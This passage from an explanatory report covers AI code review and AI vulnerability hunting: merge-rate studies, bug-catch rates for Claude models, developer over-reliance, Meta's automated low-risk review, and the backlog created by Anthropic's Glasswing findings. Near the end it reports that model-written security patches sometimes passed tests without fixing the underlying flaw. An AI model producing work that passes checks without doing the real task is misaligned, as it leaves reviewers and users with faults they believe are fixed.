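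Merge rates are even harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that teams merged 45.2% of the AI-written changes that only AI reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. The study attributes the gap to noisy AI comments, which it identified partly by searching for keywords. But people may not comment on changes they don't want, which would leave only the AI reviewer's comments. A good reviewer would also lower the merge rate by finding real faults.

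### Counting the faults that reviewers miss

To find out what a reviewer misses, researchers need a list of bugs identified some other way. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 changes from public projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which were reported later.

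Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, mentioned the bug in its five most serious comments for 79.6% of the changes where human reviewers had caught it and 64.2% of those where they had missed it. The second figure is more useful because it estimates what an AI reviewer could add to human review. The average of the two was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The models did worse on larger changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. At one large company, where such bugs were more common, scores were up to 25.5% lower.

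Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. No team of people and AI actually reviewed the code. The estimate combines the half of the bugs that people had already caught with the model's 64.2% of the other half:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 ≈ 0.82

This assumes that people using AI would still find everything they found without it. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who received an AI review focused on the lines it mentioned and barely looked elsewhere. If the developers in Yang and colleagues' projects had relied entirely on the model, they would have caught 71.9%.

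The list leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered, so the true share caught could be lower. The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, but the list had only one bug per change.

### Relying on a clean review

Trębacz said in her talk that OpenAI was already starting to see people treat the reviewer's thumbs-up as a sign that code was safe to deploy. The company's figures suggested that this was letting few faults through, but she thought the company needed to keep watching for the problem.

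*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey on the subject, which reached 2,590 developers at one multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 46% worried at least half the time that their review had been inadequate after they relied on AI, and 54% found at least half the time that the AI comments had missed important issues. Even so, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse.

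These are opinions, and only 9% of the people invited took part. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers were as confident about their wrong verdicts as about their right ones, so people's impression that reviews have improved is weak evidence of improvement. The worry about relying too much on AI may be better founded, but it doesn't show how many bad changes people approved.

One developer described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the breakage only after the merge. Developers suggested remedies for most of their difficulties with AI reviewers, such as giving the reviewer written instructions about the project, but Newman and colleagues found none for over-reliance.

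Developers who used AI to review code had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't, probably because developers with the most to review were the most likely to seek help.

Many changes may now have no human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 57.6% of the AI-written changes with a recorded review had comments only from AI reviewers, and 8.1% had comments only from people. A person may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the records can't show how many changes were merged without a person reading them.

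Meta has removed people from some code reviews. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the company's system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Developers later undid these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system accepts only changes that its rules and a risk score classify as low-risk, and these changes would probably have caused fewer problems whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would send some of these low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

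### More reports than people can handle

A critic may find more faults than people can confirm and fix. The clearest example comes from security scans of existing software rather than reviews of new changes. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives outside organisations access to its most capable models to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports some of the flaws found in open-source software to the volunteers and companies that maintain it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November.

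| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total in the ledger | 7,349 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws listed in the ledger, excluding duplicates and withdrawals. Anthropic had found about 30,000 more candidate flaws that were not yet listed.

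The first problem was a shortage of people to confirm the findings. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had checked only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). So it started a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves.

That moves the work to the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind Poireault's article, counts 34 that had been published. The project had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. It had not yet decided on the other nine. So six of the 25 reports it had decided on, or 24%, described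 a real vulnerability. Under the assumptions in the first row of the earlier table, that rate is barely high enough to make a report worth sending, and a security report usually takes longer to check than the ten minutes assumed there.

VulnCheck, a security company, also reports that Anthropic added 11,813 findings to the ledger between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by only 15. The ledger probably undercounts fixes, because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and VulnCheck had found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. There is a real backlog, but the ledger doesn't reliably show how much of the project's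 work has led to repairs.

Better critics won't necessarily shrink such a backlog. The time that people need is

number of reports × (time to check one + share that are real × time to fix one).

When an AI critic is more accurate, maintainers spend less time on false reports but more time fixing real faults, so their total work can increase. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, each of which takes half an hour to check, and a real fault takes three hours to fix. The maintainers need 125 hours if 25% of the reports are real and 320 hours if 90% are.

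AI could also write the repairs, but somebody would have to check them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to fix six serious vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. The models rarely blocked every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. The researchers chose complicated vulnerabilities, so models may do better on simpler ones.
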